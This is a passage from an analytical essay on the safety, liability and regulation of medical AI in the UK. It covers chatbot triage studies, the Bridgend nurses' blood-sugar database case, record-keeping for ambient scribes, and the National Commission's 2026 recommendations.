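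Tests of newer models only partly settle the matter. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency and made major safety errors. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, give way to a patient's own beliefs about the diagnosis, but the patient is another AI model. Neither study measures how well members of the public do with a 2026 chatbot. A newer model that asked better questions before answering might close much of the gap, and repeating the 2024 experiment would be a direct way to find out.

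### Comparing AI with doctors

Doctors make mistakes too, so a list of AI's errors is not by itself an argument against using it. The philosopher Charlotte Blease makes this point in her book *Dr. Bot*. In his review of it, *Book review*, the retired GP Richard Lehman (2025) agreed that GPs face tasks "simply beyond human capacity, however diligently we try", and thought that AI could make medicine more able and accessible. Thimbleby can hardly dispute that doctors make mistakes, because his own argument begins with the claim that skilled people make errors at predictable rates.

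Still, doctors' mistakes do not show that AI, or a doctor using AI, would make fewer. A fair test compares similar patients cared for with and without the AI system, and those without it should have the alternative they would normally use. For someone deciding at home whether to call an ambulance, that is often a search engine, which is why the control group in the chatbot study matters so much.

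AI software can outperform people without clearly helping those who use it, so its own score is not enough to show a benefit. According to Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, emergency call operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. In a Danish trial, AI software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who had its help did not improve significantly. Frequent false alarms might have made them lose confidence in the software, or they may already have been so good that there was little room to improve.

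Heart specialists had more success in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system built on a large language model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up). Even so, cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall, because they usually noticed the hallucinations. So an AI system that makes mistakes can still improve care. The result doesn't carry over to patients who use a chatbot alone, since they have no cardiologist to correct it.

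A lower average error rate might also hide a new kind of harm. If a system prevented many small delays but occasionally told someone with a bleed on the brain to rest, counting every error equally would make it look safer than it was. A fault in a widely used model could affect patients everywhere until the company fixed it, many more than one doctor's blind spot would. A trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss such a fault, so hospitals would have to keep counting errors after they introduced the system. Staff would also need to report the errors they had corrected themselves, which the anaesthetist who rebooted the ventilator saw no reason to do.

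## Who answers when medical AI causes harm

Thimbleby was an expert witness for nurses whose paper notes did not match a hospital database. Investigators had relied on the computer records and blamed the nurses. None of the software used AI, but the case shows what evidence an investigator needs, and an AI system can make that evidence harder to get.

### The Bridgend nurses

Nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, Wales, tested patients' blood sugar with a handheld meter made by Abbott. They wrote each reading in the patient's paper notes, and the meter stored it too. When someone later docked the meter, it sent its readings to a hospital database. Investigators found readings in the notes that were missing from the database, and concluded that the nurses had made them up.

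Thimbleby (2018) writes in *Misunderstanding IT* that the hospital disciplined about 70 nurses. Prosecutors charged five with wilful neglect, and three of them pleaded guilty. The other two, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh, went on trial in Cardiff in 2015, accused of inventing readings for ten patients between them.

Thimbleby, working for the defence, traced each reading's path. Software sent readings in the expected form to the main database and the rest to a reject folder. A reading could end up in the reject folder if a nurse scanned her own staff card instead of the patient's barcode, a shortcut the meter allowed. Thimbleby counted about 700 uses of this shortcut under 200 staff IDs. But neither he nor the other expert, Phillip Starling of the ECRI Institute, saw the reject folder until the hearing was under way.

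None of the 18,546 rejected tests in the folder matched the missing readings. The number of accepted tests each day followed the number of patients, with dips in August and at Christmas, but rejected tests fell to zero for long periods and then jumped to almost double the number of accepted ones. The two experts jointly concluded that the folder had lost a significant amount of data. An Abbott support specialist then testified that he had moved rejected readings back into the main database while helping the hospital in 2013. He had not known about an investigation and had kept no notes.

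The judge in *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (2017), Tom Crowther, therefore ruled that a reading's absence from the database could not show that it had never arrived. He excluded the database evidence, and the prosecution offered no other evidence. He then directed the jury to find the nurses not guilty, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes, lose data and mangle things*.

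Shorter accounts of the case claim more than the ruling found. Swansea University writes that the company's chief engineer had deleted the crucial data, and Thimbleby told ICT&health that the cause turned out to be a computer problem. Crowther did not find that anyone had deleted the missing readings. Thimbleby's article also quotes a passage about lost data as the judge's words, although the passage appears to summarise the defence barrister's argument. Even according to that passage, there was no way to tell whether the missing files had gone back into the database or disappeared. The court found that the records could not prove the nurses had cheated, but it did not determine why the readings were missing.

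The guilty pleas complicate the story further. The same judge jailed two of the three nurses and gave the third a community order, the BBC reported in *Nurses jailed over faked results*. They had made 81 false entries between them, which he called "clear-eyed and calculated deception". Some sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon scandal pleaded guilty because the computer evidence against them seemed impossible to challenge, but these nurses' lawyers spoke of stress and cutting corners. Suspicion had begun when one nurse's notes disagreed with a meter, and both experts thought the meters were reliable.

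So many similar mistakes suggest a common cause, as Thimbleby argued, but the cause need not be a computer. Nurses who learnt a bad habit from each other on short-staffed night shifts would leave a similar pattern.

### What an investigator could recover from an AI system

Thimbleby objects to the legal presumption, in force when he wrote in 2018, that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. He quotes the barrister Stephen Mason, who calls this hypocritical because lawyers also write contracts in which customers accept that software contains errors. Cahill and Pugh escaped the effects of the presumption only after experts had worked for hundreds of hours. Nurses at an internal hearing rarely have such help. In one disciplinary case, Thimbleby says, the hospital went on to use database evidence that the judge had excluded.

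Thimbleby suggests giving every blood test a serial number, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a lost result. He would also change the law so that a manufacturer is presumed liable for any lost or corrupted data if it can't produce a complete log of the data it processed.

Thimbleby had databases in mind, and an AI system would need a much fuller log. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A patient might say she is allergic to penicillin, the scribe might write that she isn't, and the doctor might sign the note. If the hospital keeps only the signed note, the mistake will look like the doctor's, just as a pump's log can make a key bounce look like a nurse's typing error. An investigator would need the recording, the original draft and the doctor's edits to find out where the mistake began. Keeping them would create a privacy risk, because recordings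 of consultations are highly sensitive.

Running the software again wouldn't replace these records, because language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same recording might produce a correct note the second time. An investigator with the same version of the model and the same settings could process the recording 1,000 times. If 40 of the notes got the allergy wrong, that would be good evidence that the software was prone to the error, but only the saved draft could show what it wrote on the day. If the supplier had since replaced the model and kept no copy, the investigator couldn't run this test.

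Thimbleby's rule would give suppliers a strong reason to keep drafts and old versions, but it would not determine who is liable when a complete log shows that the software got the allergy wrong.

### Rules for products and rules for people

Thimbleby wants the law to cover the people who write medical software as well as the software itself. He compares today's developers with the quack doctors who practised before the Medical Act of 1858, which set up a register so that patients could tell who was qualified. He told Swansea University that "it is time the Government legislated" to protect people from "quack computer systems". He points out that a nurse needs a degree and registration to use a blood-sugar meter, while someone with no qualifications could start programming one.

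For the software, he and Prue Thimbleby call for certification against safety and quality standards, and their booklet also describes safety ratings.

Thimbleby complained to ICT&health that healthcare software has nothing like the UK's yearly safety test for cars, but he is wrong about products. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device and must meet safety requirements before it goes on sale. An independent body checks the riskier devices, while manufacturers of most devices in Class I, the lowest class, declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

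Two NHS standards in England cover health IT more widely, including software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify clinical hazards, reduce the risks and set out the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 places similar duties on the organisation that deploys the software. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer.

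Thimbleby knew that product rules existed. In his 2018 article, he says that Abbott's system carried a CE mark, the European sign that a product meets legal requirements, but that the mark showed little about how dependable the system was in a real hospital. He adds that the manufacturer argued in court that, because its products were regulated, any problems must be the nurses' fault. A weak check can therefore help shift blame onto staff as well as miss a fault. A fairer version of his claim would be that checks exist but are often shallow, and that no outsider routinely retests hospital software as a garage retests a car.

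Thimbleby is closer to the truth about people's qualifications. UK law does not require medical device programmers to hold a licence. A clinical safety officer must be a registered clinician but needn't be a software engineer. ISO 13485, a quality standard that many device manufacturers follow, requires competent staff but largely leaves the manufacturer to judge who is competent.

It is less clear whether licensing programmers would make patients safer, and Thimbleby offers no trial or comparison between countries to show that it would. Licensing might not have helped in Bridgend, where the known failures included a support specialist not keeping notes and a hospital not switching on the feature that linked every test to a patient. Thimbleby says developers would welcome the rule because their salaries would rise, but higher salaries would also make software more expensive.

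Licensing would be even harder to apply to AI. One company may train a language model for general use, another may turn it into a scribe, and a hospital may then write its own instructions for it. Even a well-qualified developer can't fully predict what the model will do. Thimbleby wanted manufacturers to prove mathematically that their code is correct, and to make products "simple enough for them to understand". A proof needs a precise specification, and nobody has one for good medical advice. Applied literally, his standard would keep chatbots out of medicine, although he was writing about equipment such as blood-sugar meters.

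Safety ratings also suit simple devices better than chatbots. A pump's rating could reflect how many tenfold errors its keypad blocks, and a hospital could use it to compare two pumps. A chatbot's rating would depend heavily on who was using the chatbot, since those that Bean and colleagues tested did far better on their own than with real users. The next update might also make the rating out of date.

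### Clinicians as liability sinks

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. When an AI system makes a mistake, a person or an organisation therefore has to answer for it in court.

Lawton and colleagues (2024) warned that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing the liability for systems that other people designed. A doctor who has the final say over an AI system's advice is an obvious target for a negligence claim. Suing the manufacturer can be harder because, although the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, it is uncertain whether software on its own counts as a product. This is the legal side of design-induced error, in which the person who made the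 last mistake is easier to identify than the people whose design made it likely.

In NHS hospitals the employer usually pays damages for negligence, so the doctor is unlikely to face a ruinous bill. But the employer can still dismiss staff, and a regulator can still strike them off. Staff in Bridgend risked both, as well as prison.

The rules on ambient scribes can leave responsibility with the clinician. In June 2025 NHS England told health organisations to stop using scribes that did not meet its requirements. In guidance that spring, it had said that scribes which summarise a consultation would probably qualify as medical devices and need registration with the MHRA. The MHRA has since taken a narrower view. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under newer MHRA guidance, some products intended only to transcribe, summarise,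 draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review" are not regulated as devices.

This makes the clinician's review the main safeguard, but automation bias makes people poor at checking software that is usually right. There is still a case for relying on clinicians to check an AI scribe's notes, because the doctor was in the room and may remember what the patient said, whereas she often can't tell why a model has flagged an X-ray. But careful checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use a scribe. The NHS standards on clinical risk can still apply to a scribe that isn't a medical device, so the supplier and the hospital also have some responsibility.

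### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. A year later the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main proposal for new AI models is staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely with real patients.

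Several of the Commission's other recommendations resemble Thimbleby's. It wants devices to be monitored throughout their working lives, which would be more frequent than an annual car test. It wants the public to be able to look up a particular device's safety information, including adverse incidents. This would be less immediate than a rating on the product, but could give a buyer more information. It also wants the MHRA to have stronger powers, including fines. HTN reports that the Commission is concerned that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices whose risks and benefits are poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight before use.

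The Commission proposes dividing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators, and having contracts state who controls which risks. That might have helped in Bridgend, where nobody seems to have been looking after the rejected data. But a contract between a hospital and a supplier doesn't by itself protect a nurse from prosecution. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks, but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law.

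None of the measures in the Commission's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), would require developers to hold a qualification. The Commission focuses on how products behave in use, which makes sense for AI because a qualified team can still build a model that fails at a new hospital.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing AI devices and the rules for them, as the Health Research Authority reported in *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they go on sale. Accepting a recommendation does not change the law,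 and the response sets out only initial next steps.

### The cost of delay

Alastair Denniston, the NHS consultant who chaired the Commission, wants AI to reach patients quickly as well as safely. "We innovate because we believe tomorrow's healthcare can be better than today's", he said when the report came out. If he is right, delay also harms patients. If a tool that spots strokes earlier waits an extra year for approval, some people will have strokes that it would have caught. Slow rules can also keep a worse version of a model in use, and HTN reports that the Commission thinks the current framework makes timely updates difficult.

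Thimbleby's best answer is that delaying a tool leads to deaths only if the tool works, and he thinks most success stories in digital health have little evidence behind them. Denniston would not dispute the need for evidence, since he said that AI has to "earn its place". They disagree more about how much evidence hospitals need before using a tool.

Suppose an AI tool has a 70% chance of saving ten lives a month across the NHS and a 30% chance of costing twenty. Introducing it everywhere at once would save one life a month on average:

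0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the NHS instead spent three months finding out which kind of tool it had, and then used it only if it saved lives, it would save an average of three fewer lives during the test. After that it would save an average of seven a month instead of one. But if the tool had a 99% chance of being good, the same test would mean saving about 29 fewer lives over the three months and only 0.2 more a month afterwards, so it would take about 12 years to make up the difference.

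Thimbleby's caution therefore makes most sense for tools with weak evidence and a real chance of serious harm. The example also assumes that nobody would notice the deaths without a test. Good monitoring would make starting early less dangerous, and staged authorisation would let some patients benefit during the test. Both depend on hospitals recording what the software did, and the hospital in Bridgend failed to keep reliable records even with a blood-sugar meter.

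Thimbleby's comparison with nuclear power is less helpful here, because other power stations can often replace an idle reactor's electricity, while a patient whose stroke goes unnoticed may have no substitute for the missing tool. He counts the people harmed by bad software but doesn't estimate how many would suffer while waiting for good software.
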